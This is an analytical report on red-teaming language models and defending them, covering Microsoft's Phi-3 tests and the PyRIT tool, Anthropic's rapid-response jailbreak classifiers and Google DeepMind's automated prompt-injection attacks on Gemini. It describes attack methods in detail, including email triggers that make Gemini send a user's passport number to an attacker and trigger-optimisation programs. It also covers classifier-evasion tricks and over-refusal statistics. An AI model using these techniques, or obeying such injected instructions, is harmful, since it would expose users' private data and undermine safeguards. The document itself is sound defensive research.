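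1. The developers collect safety data. They adapt public datasets, partly by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers, and add examples aimed at weaknesses that the red team has reported.
2. They retrain the model on this data mixed with ordinary training examples. The model first learns to imitate good answers, and then to prefer the better of two answers.
3. They measure safety and general quality, and choose which versions to send to the red team.
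4. The red team attacks those versions.
5. The developers combine the red team's findings with the benchmark results to decide what the next round of data should cover.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. The low-skilled user asked directly for harmful content, while the intermediate user tried encodings and jailbreaks copied from the internet. Both also attacked over several turns of conversation. The intermediate user might first get the model to say yes to a series of harmless questions, or use Crescendo, a method that starts innocently and escalates step by step.

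After several rounds, harmful responses to a set of the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average. Haider and colleagues warn that the rates of harmful responses in these tests are higher than in ordinary use, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke such responses. The 75% figure may overstate how well the repair works against new attacks. The red team's findings had shaped the training data, so the models may have done unusually well on that team's prompts.

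The finished models' results on other tests are less impressive. Phi-2 is an earlier Microsoft model, and the last three in the table come from other companies.

| Model | Harmful output in a simulated jailbreak test | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 15.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 12.3% | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 10.7% | 96.5% | 26.4% |
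| Phi-3-medium | 11.1% | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 11.4% | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.0% | 81.5% | 2.4% |

In the jailbreak test, GPT-4 acted as the attacker over several turns and also judged the answers. The Phi-3 models did only slightly better than Phi-2, which gives no sign of a 75% improvement, although Phi-2 is a different model and so this is not a true before-and-after comparison. The refusal columns come from XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that may look suspicious. Phi-3-small refused nearly every harmful prompt, but also more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and far fewer harmless ones, so refusing most harmful prompts does not require this many mistaken refusals.

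In August 2024 Microsoft announced a multilingual version, Phi-3.5-MoE. Fluent speakers attacked it in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages, even though, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, its safety training had been only in English. But role-play over several turns produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language tested.

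The red team had two weeks to test the next model, Phi-4. It found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The red team also computed strings of characters that bypassed Phi-3-medium's safeguards and found that they did not work on Phi-4. The result was encouraging, but the test was not an adaptive attack, which would have required computing strings against Phi-4 itself.

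Two weeks may not be enough to find a given weakness. If testers need 20 days on average, as in the race model, their chance of finding it within 14 days is 1 − e^(−14/20), or about 50%.

### What PyRIT automates

The red team could not test so many products by hand, so it wrote PyRIT, a toolkit that anyone can download. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, divide it into six components. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant will write a phishing email:

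- The datasets contain prompts and known jailbreaks, with a gap where the tester's request goes.
- Converters disguise the result, for example by translating it, encoding it or placing it in an image.
- Targets deliver it. A target can be the model itself, or an email or web page that the model will read.
- Scorers judge whether the attack worked, using fixed rules or another model.
- The memory records each message before and after conversion, along with the reply.
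- Orchestrators run the other components in order. In a longer attack, one model reads each reply and writes the next message.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password at each of ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o writing the messages, PyRIT extracted the passwords from the first four levels. The test shows that the loop works without a person writing each message, but it is only limited evidence of what PyRIT can do against a commercial product.

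Automation also makes it practical to repeat an attack many times and estimate how often it works. Automated tools can now run more kinds of attack. The Phi-3 testers carried out Crescendo by hand, but PyRIT could run it by October 2024.

People still choose what to attack, design attacks that pass through several parts of a product and decide what counts as a new kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues find automatic scoring adequate for obvious hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In the Phi-3 tests, red team members checked PyRIT's scores and corrected them where necessary. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's researchers have since found that common ways of using one model to judge another can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

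### More products than the red team can test

A central team can reuse what it learns. Once its members know how to hide instructions in a document, they can try the method on every assistant that reads documents and add it to PyRIT for others to use. A product team that tested only its own assistant would have to discover the method itself.

The drawback of a central team is that it cannot examine everything. In 2025 the AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations, 1.5 times its 2024 total. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. That is about one operation for every 25 reviews, but the comparison is imprecise because the periods only partly overlap and one operation can cover several products.

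Microsoft deals with this by reserving the red team for novel, high-impact technologies and high-risk uses. Employees answer a few factual questions about each project, and an automatic process decides which requirements apply. Microsoft has added quality checks to this sorting. These checks matter because a dangerous product that looks routine might never reach the red team. The counts do not show how long products wait for a test, or how many ship without one because the team is busy.

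Product teams do much of the testing themselves, which also helps make up for a central team's limited knowledge of each product. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluated the answers. The developers of the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, even though the request did not mention children. They made the child-safety filter more sensitive, which did not require retraining the model, and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. They later built their own testing platform for the model's successor.

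Outsiders have reason to be cautious about such accounts. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed company practice and research and found that it remained unclear what red teaming involves. They think it can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and arrange meetings, shows why they might worry. Microsoft reports that tests found "a higher degree of resistance" to jailbreaks and prompt injections, but the account gives no attack success rate, so readers cannot tell how often attacks succeeded.

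### Bringing in outsiders

Microsoft acknowledges that its own staff cannot cover every language, region and specialist subject. In July 2026 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of the AI Red Team announced the External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026). Siva Kumar had also worked on the 2020 interview study of 28 organisations.

The alliance has two parts. The first gives money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) and NYU (2026) each report a gift of $25,000. If every laboratory received that amount, the total would be $450,000. The second part is a network of specialists who can join the red team's operations when the team lacks the necessary expertise.

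Microsoft attaches no conditions to the university gifts, so that the researchers can choose their own questions. They therefore need not test a Microsoft product or report anything to the red team. The gifts may lead to better methods over several years, but the specialist network is more likely to shorten discovery times, because its members will attack actual products. Microsoft also hires outside testing firms and works with government evaluators, and public contests are another way to find attackers.

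### After release

Microsoft accepted the limits of testing before release in May 2026, when it published another tool, RAMPART, and said that AI safety must become continuous "rather than a periodic checkpoint". Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) explains that PyRIT mainly helps security researchers attack a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers. They can turn a safety requirement into a test and run it repeatedly. This should catch an old weakness that returns after an update, but a new kind of attack will still get through until someone writes a test for it.

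Microsoft also monitors its products in use. It has built a system that searches the logs of M365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, for jailbreaks spread over several turns, prompt injections and tampering with the assistant's memory. The system can search old logs as well as new ones, so defenders who learn of an attack can check whether anyone used it earlier.

Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, so customers relying on that log alone could not have detected a theft. Microsoft had kept logs of the activity in a separate system, and its staff analysed over 90 million entries to find out who might have been affected. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness, and Microsoft repaired the audit log. The Transparency Report gives no dates, so the discovery and repair times cannot be compared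 with Tay's.

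## Anthropic's defences built from the first observed jailbreaks

Microsoft's red team attacks products before release and expects to miss some weaknesses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has likewise built much of its defence against jailbreaks on the expectation that some will succeed. Its staff try to notice successful attacks early, then block them and close variants.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued for this approach in *Rapid Response*. Attackers have publicly broken some of the best fixed defences for language models within hours of release. They also tend to start from a jailbreak that works and alter it when the defence changes, so a defender can learn much about later attacks from the first. A defender who can use one example to block a whole family of jailbreaks faster than attackers can invent a new family does not need an unbreakable system. Barth and colleagues'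 theorem on reactive defence rests on a similar assumption, that seeing one attack lets the defender make the whole route more expensive.

### Blocking a family after one example

Peng and colleagues tested the idea in five steps:

1. They ran six known jailbreak methods against GPT-4o and two small models that anyone can download. A filter, itself a language model, checked each message before the main model answered it.
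2. They showed the defender one or a few successful jailbreaks from each method.
3. Another language model summarised how each jailbreak worked and wrote variants that asked for other harmful things. It made 1,000 attempts per method.
4. The defender used the variants, together with harmless messages, to update a defence.
5. They tested the defence on new attacks by the same methods and on altered versions that the defender had never seen. For example, a defender who had seen requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, then faced requests in Morse code.

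They compared five defences:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | The filter trains on the variants | Best on both familiar and unfamiliar attacks |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns, and the system blocks any message that matches one | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on unfamiliar ones |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier sorts messages by a numerical summary of their content | Also lost much of its effect on unfamiliar attacks |
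| Examples for the filter | The filter sees the five most similar known attacks before it judges a message | Lost less of its effect on unfamiliar attacks |
| Added instruction | A language model writes a line to add to the user's message that neutralises the attack | Sometimes did better on unfamiliar attacks |

Given one example of each jailbreak method, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unfamiliar ones. Much of this reduction came from training on variants of the observed jailbreaks. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on repeated copies of those jailbreaks, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants.

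Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest, which was about 50 times larger, lowered the success rate of attacks on the retrained filter by roughly 40%, though not steadily, and barely helped the other defences. Peng and colleagues suspect that how readily the model writes jailbreaks, and how similar it is to the model that produced the original attacks, also matter. A company with a limited budget should probably spend it on more variants before a better model.

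All five defences increased refusals of harmless messages. The increase was very small for the retrained filter, but Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep refusals at their original level. They had also trained it on messages from the collection they used for the test, so a company's own users might see a larger increase.

The experiment leaves out detection, the hardest part of the job. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, so they do not measure how long detection takes. They also chose the unfamiliar variants themselves, so the test included no adaptive attacks. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it.

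### Monitoring and repair since 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment on about 16,000 prompts that outside human testers had written against an earlier system. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants from the first half and trained a filter on the variants. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

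This is better evidence than the 2024 benchmark, because people wrote the later prompts without knowing anyone would use them this way. But they were attacking the old filter, so this was not an adaptive attack either. At 0.53% per attempt, someone making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 41% of the time, although one answer is of limited use to an attacker who needs dozens.

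AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Against jailbreaks, it has four main parts:

- Real-time classifiers check users' messages and the model's answers during the conversation and block dangerous ones. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers, because it trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules.
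- Offline monitoring examines conversations afterwards. Its classifiers can be slower and more powerful because no user is waiting for them.
- Threat intelligence comes from outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic also pays bounties for reports of jailbreaks.
- Rapid repair turns an observed jailbreak into variants and trains a new classifier on them, as in the 2024 experiment.

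Anthropic listed the same parts in its Risk Report of February 2026. Its threat-intelligence team also investigates misuse and bans accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company writes that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

According to the 2025 report, building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another one to two hours, although deploying it can add days. Anthropic expects to make such adjustments in one to ten days in many cases, and to need weeks or months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness. These longer figures are plans rather than records of completed repairs.

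Anthropic gives no detection times in that report or in the overview of its 2026 threat-intelligence report. This is a serious gap, because a three-day repair does little good if the jailbreak has already circulated privately for two months.

Anthropic forecast that, with detection and repair combined, highly effective jailbreaks that work across a whole subject would be publicly available online on at most one day in every five to ten. If each one lasted five days from publication to repair, new ones could appear no more than about once every 25 to 50 days for the forecast to hold. Anthropic made the forecast while introducing the protections, so it had no record of attacks on them to draw on.

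### The repair of Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more precise dates for a repair in June 2026. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

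The Amazon researchers therefore found the weakness no later than three days after release. If Anthropic learned of it by 12 June, it fixed the weakness within 18 days. The new classifier may have been ready well before the 18 days were up, since the return also depended on the government.

That classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique, though Peng and colleagues would have wanted one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had complained before the change that the model was too restrictive.

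Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It had no agreed scale for making that argument to the government, so it has since drafted one with several other companies. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily an attacker can obtain it.

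For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This should reduce delays in handling reports, but it will not reveal jailbreaks that nobody reports.

### Attacks that leave nothing to learn from

Like the reactive defender in Barth and colleagues' game, Anthropic has to see attacks and survive them. Peng and colleagues think rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single answer could directly cause substantial harm.

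Anthropic's 2025 argument depended on such answers being rare. The company expected that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that lasted a few days would not be enough. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a full plan in a short time and carry it out without the model.

A small trial gives some evidence that even a working jailbreak has limited value. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Those with an unprotected model did significantly better than those with only the internet. Those who used a known jailbreak on a protected model did about as well as the internet group. But each group had only eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming the result applies to all jailbreaks.

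Monitoring missed a weakness in Anthropic's own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help, so for eleven months the company had no attack to react to. A red team that sent a forbidden request through every route to the model would probably have found the gap quickly.

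Attackers can also hide. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a case from May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller serving dozens of researchers in a country where it does not offer Claude. The reseller used a channel that stores no conversations, which would leave offline monitoring little to examine. It also automatically sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities, and within weeks the researchers were again using Claude to edit their work.

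The real-time classifier detected the activity well here, but containment lasted only days. In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning bird flu experiments with Claude. In its 2025 argument, Anthropic assumed a weapon builder would need that much access. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* quotes Anthropic as explaining that safeguards on its older models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The newest models have broader restrictions.

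For the gravest misuse, Anthropic therefore also looks for weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Before the 2025 release, it disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques, producing about 10,000 test prompts. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or its answer in 99.7% of cases. This was a useful check, but only against known techniques. Anthropic also lets American and British government evaluators attack its safeguards. They built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into one that worked across a whole subject, so Anthropic could learn from it without waiting for a criminal to find it.

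With Fable 5, Anthropic went further and blocked almost all biology requests at launch, sending them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company learned from harmless requests it had wrongly blocked, which is much safer than learning from successful attacks. Users with legitimate biology questions had to use the weaker model in the meantime, but Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

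### Updating a filter or retraining the model

A filter update usually involves some training too, but of a small classifier rather than the large model it guards. The difference in speed can be large:

| | Adjust the filter | Redesign the filter | Retrain the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often one to ten days | Weeks to months | Anthropic gives no time |
| Breadth | Attacks similar to those already seen, in the subjects the filter covers | Kinds of attack that the old design could not recognise | Potentially all subjects, including where no filter runs |
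| Wrongly refused requests | Rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions | Can fall if the new design is more accurate | Can rise, as with Microsoft's Phi-3 models |

Adjusting a filter may not be enough to stop some attacks. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers judged messages and answers separately. Attackers got the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that its answers looked harmless on their own. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. The new classifier cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50% more computation.

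Anthropic then added a low-compute first check that uses the model's internal calculations, and passed only suspicious exchanges to the more powerful classifiers. The extra computation fell from 23.7% for the first generation to about 1%. During a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, while the first generation had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

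The redesign came about a year after the original, so it counts as a slow repair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. CNAS (2026), a policy institute in Washington, notes that testers still found narrower jailbreaks.

Retraining the guarded model could offer protection even when no filter is switched on. Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but it lists training models to resist disguised answers as future work, so its publications don't directly compare this training with a filter update. Retraining is also harder to undo. When the biology filter refused too much, Anthropic could loosen it without changing Fable 5, but a model that has learned to refuse too much has to be trained again.

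## Google DeepMind's automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on its assistant Gemini has come closer than Anthropic's work to comparing filters with retraining. Its researchers attacked one version with defences added, trained the next version on attacks that had worked, then attacked that version too. They studied prompt injection, while most of Anthropic's published work concerns jailbreaks.

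Google also has people imitate real attackers. *Gemini* (2023) describes adversary simulations, in which testers follow realistic attack scenarios and pursue an attacker's goals, such as getting the model to take an unauthorised action or reveal its confidential instructions. Together with a second, "sociotechnical" kind of red teaming, these tests range from everyday questions to expert attacks. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, specialised teams carry out the simulations and work with product teams to fix the problems they find. Google's security and safety staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check whether it is a duplicate and assign it to an owner.

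Google DeepMind's researchers found their first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand. Manual testing soon could not keep up, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), because new versions arrived quickly and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Since early 2024 the researchers have used programs to attack each version.

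### An email that steals a passport number

Suppose a user has mentioned their passport number to Gemini and later asks for a summary of their latest email. That email came from an attacker and contains instructions, which Shi and colleagues call the trigger. If the attack works, Gemini sends the passport number to the attacker.

The attacker controls only the email. They do not know the passport number and cannot see the conversation, so they need a trigger that works whatever the details are. Such a trigger is also more dangerous, because the attacker can send it to many people at no extra cost. Shi and colleagues define the best trigger as the text x that maximises

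```
E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ]
```

Here M(u, d, x) is Gemini's output given the user's request u, the private data d and the trigger x. The judge A returns 1 if the output contains a command that sends d to the attacker in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the requests and private data that the attacker might encounter.

An attacker cannot calculate this average, because they do not have other people's conversations. They can invent N conversations instead and look for a trigger that minimises the failure rate:

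```
loss(x) = (number of invented conversations where A = 0) / N
```

A trigger that works in 15 of 50 conversations has a loss of 0.7. If the attacker can also see the probability the model assigns to each output, they can instead use the average negative logarithm of the probability of success as the loss. This loss falls as a trigger gets closer to success, even if the trigger still fails.

Shi and colleagues wrote thousands of synthetic conversations, each up to ten turns long. For each scenario they made 2,000 prompts, each with its own conversation and piece of private data, and divided them into training, validation and test sets. The published scenarios cover three kinds of data (passport numbers, social security numbers and password reset tokens), two text formats, and either email or a calendar, which makes 12 combinations. The attack success rate is the share of unseen test conversations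 in which the best trigger obtained the data.

A simple automatic check determines whether an attack succeeded. Gemini must issue the command with the private data in it and, in the email scenarios, the attacker's address. Writing the command out as text does not count. This makes the result easier to score than harmful advice, which Microsoft's red team often has to judge by hand.

Shi and colleagues tested the model alone, in a controlled environment. The Gemini product has further safeguards, and Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a layered strategy for protecting it. The tests also assumed that Gemini always retrieves the malicious message and that no monitoring or query limit hinders the attacker. The success rates therefore measure how vulnerable the model is, and may be much higher than an attacker would achieve against the product. There was no blue team, so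 the tests provide no detection times.

### How programs improve a trigger

The attack programs all work in roughly the same way. They propose a trigger, score it, keep the better candidates and try again. Shi and colleagues used four:

- Actor-critic uses one model to write triggers and another to suggest improvements. The score is based on how probable Gemini considers the malicious command.
- Beam search starts with a plain request and adds random pieces of text to the end. It keeps additions that make the malicious command more probable, even if they look like gibberish to a person.
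- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes triggers in ordinary language and needs only Gemini's replies. It counts how many edits would turn a reply into the command the attacker wants, and favours triggers that need fewer.
- Linear generation takes triggers that already work and has a model adapt them to new situations. It can produce thousands, so the researchers used it mainly to make training data.

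The programs test each trigger on a random batch of 25 to 50 conversations at each step, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. In every scenario, at least one of the first three attacks succeeded in over 70% of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defences. Finding a highly successful trigger cost less than $10.

Scoring the triggers is the hard part of these attacks. Averaging the probability over a whole command can hide a low probability at the beginning, where Gemini has to start calling the tool. The score also penalises harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues randomly removed vowels and changed capital letters in a weak trigger. Within 100 steps, the trigger's success rate on the validation conversations rose from 4% to 32%, but the probability score correlated little with success. Better scoring could therefore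 produce stronger attacks, and a failed search is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Eight defences under fixed and adaptive attack

Shi and colleagues next tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 in the scenario where an attacker uses a calendar entry to steal a passport number. In the fixed test, they used triggers developed against Gemini without the defence, while in the adaptive test they ran the attack programs again with the defence in place.

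Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent, first for fixed triggers and then for adaptive ones. Without any defence, the rates were 96.8% for actor-critic, 98.6% for beam search and 100% for TAP.

| Defence | How it works | Actor-critic | Beam search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Gemini receives a description and examples of prompt injection | 46.2 → 59.8 | 34.4 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 98.4 |
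| Spotlighting | Special markers break up the retrieved text, and Gemini is told not to trust instructions in it | 18.0 → 82.4 | 13.0 → 64.8 | 75.2 → 82.2 |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the retrieved text | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 |
| Warning | An instruction after the retrieved text tells Gemini not to expose private information | 5.8 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter | A filter blocks text that a language model finds very improbable | 65.4 → 75.0 | 97.8 → 68.0 | 99.8 → 62.4 |
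| Self-reflection | Gemini checks the retrieved text and its own planned response | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 |
| Retrieved-data classifier | A separate model checks the retrieved text and the planned response | 68.2 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 14.8 | 37.6 → 10.8 |
| User-instruction classifier | A separate model checks whether the planned response fits the user's request, without seeing the retrieved text | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 |

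Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can overstate how well it works. The actor-critic attack succeeded 18% of the time against spotlighting, but 82% of the time once it could adapt to the defence's markers. Across all defences and attacks, the adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of 24 cases.

It did worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attack program poor feedback without being much harder to break. An attacker can use whichever trigger works better, so it makes sense to judge each defence by the highest number in its row. By that standard, the retrieved-data classifier lets through 68% of attacks, despite its low adaptive rates. Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier stay below 11%.

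Both defences have drawbacks. The warning could stop Gemini from sharing private information when the user wants it to. The user-instruction classifier can easily flag an email sent when the user asked only for a summary, but it may miss an attack in which the user asks Gemini to forward messages to a work account and a trigger changes the address. It may also block harmless commands that seem unrelated to the request, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They think both defences probably fit the simple test too closely, since each attack needed only one extra command.

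Results for one version of Gemini may not hold for the next. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting held all three attacks to success rates of 3% or less in fixed tests with email. On Gemini 2.0, TAP succeeded 75% of the time in the fixed calendar test. The scenarios differ, so the change in model may not explain the whole gap. Shi and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation for every new version.

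### Training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks

Google DeepMind used the attack programs to make training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. The researchers created varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data.
2. They ran TAP, beam search and actor-critic, then used linear generation to turn the successful triggers into thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they used the warning defence to get a safe response from the model. The user-instruction classifier helped them discard responses that still followed the trigger.
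4. They trained Gemini to give the safe responses, and also trained it on attacks through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

The warning and the classifier were therefore useful in training, even though their drawbacks make them awkward to use in a product. The training data also concentrated on attacks that had recently worked. Peng and colleagues similarly trained a filter on variants of an observed jailbreak, but Google used attacks from its own programs and trained Gemini itself on them.

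Shi and colleagues included the email tool in training and left out the calendar tool, so that they could test whether the lesson carried over. They then ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller and faster version, with no other defence:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
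| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from about 89% to about 42%. Training nearly eliminated the gibberish triggers, even for the calendar. It did much less against triggers in ordinary language, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best triggers than it had against Gemini 2.0.

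Shi and colleagues also ran a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with triggers developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, though none of the tools in the prompts had appeared in the training. Gemini 2.5 did much better here than in the adaptive tests, and the researchers write that without those tests they would have overestimated its robustness. The adaptive tests used the same attack programs as the training, however, so they do not measure how well Gemini 2.5 resists a new method.

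Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably accounts for most of the improvement. At a 6.2% success rate, an attacker who sent the trigger to 1,000 users in the same situation would still get about 62 passport numbers if nothing else stopped the attack.

Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability from the attack training. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other top models, but this score does not show how the model would have done without the training.

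The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro has different weaknesses from Flash. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), beam search succeeded 63.8% of the time against Pro and 4.2% against Flash, while TAP succeeded 30.8% of the time against Pro. The report also shows uneven progress between versions, with TAP's success rate rising from about 82% on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 98.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, then falling to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shi and colleagues found that models can be easier to attack when they follow instructions better, because the trigger is itself an instruction.

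### Breaking 12 published defences

Several of the same researchers joined colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere to test whether other published defences had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

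The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. In some attacks, they calculated which changes to the text would help. In others, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack, a method OpenAI has also used against its Atlas browser agent. In a third kind, a language model altered the most promising triggers over many rounds. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the defences.

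| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success on each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% on MetaSecAlign; every attempt worked on the other two |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% on PIGuard, about 90% or more on the others |
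| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case; 95% on MELON when the attacker knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign had allowed only 2% of attacks in a fixed test. The search program broke MELON 76% of the time, even without knowing how the defence worked. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show which defence is best. Results also depend on the underlying model. With spotlighting, for example, the search program succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

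With no added defence, the search program succeeded in every scenario it tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's own tests found much lower success rates, but the two studies define success differently. Nasr and colleagues let the program use up to 800 queries to develop a trigger for each scenario. Google's researchers required a single trigger to work across hundreds of previously unseen conversations. The first test may be closer to an attack on one particular victim, and the second to an attack that sends the same email to thousands of strangers.

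Human contestants collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program broke 69%. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because many people worked on each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, one broke 75% and the other two broke less than the program did. These results therefore don't support replacing a human red team with automated testing.

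Nasr and colleagues also found that automatic judges can be unreliable. One of their attack programs learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. Google's judge is harder to exploit this way because it looks for a specific command.

### What adaptive tests change in a defence

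The results give developers good reason to drop some filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a filter but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard, and most adaptive attacks get past these filters anyway. Nasr and colleagues still think filters can be worthwhile against unsophisticated attackers, so developers may want to use an inexpensive one that rarely interferes with ordinary tasks.

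Training data has to change as attacks do, and Google DeepMind plans to keep adding data from attacks on current models. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the automated attacks as a way to measure improvements.

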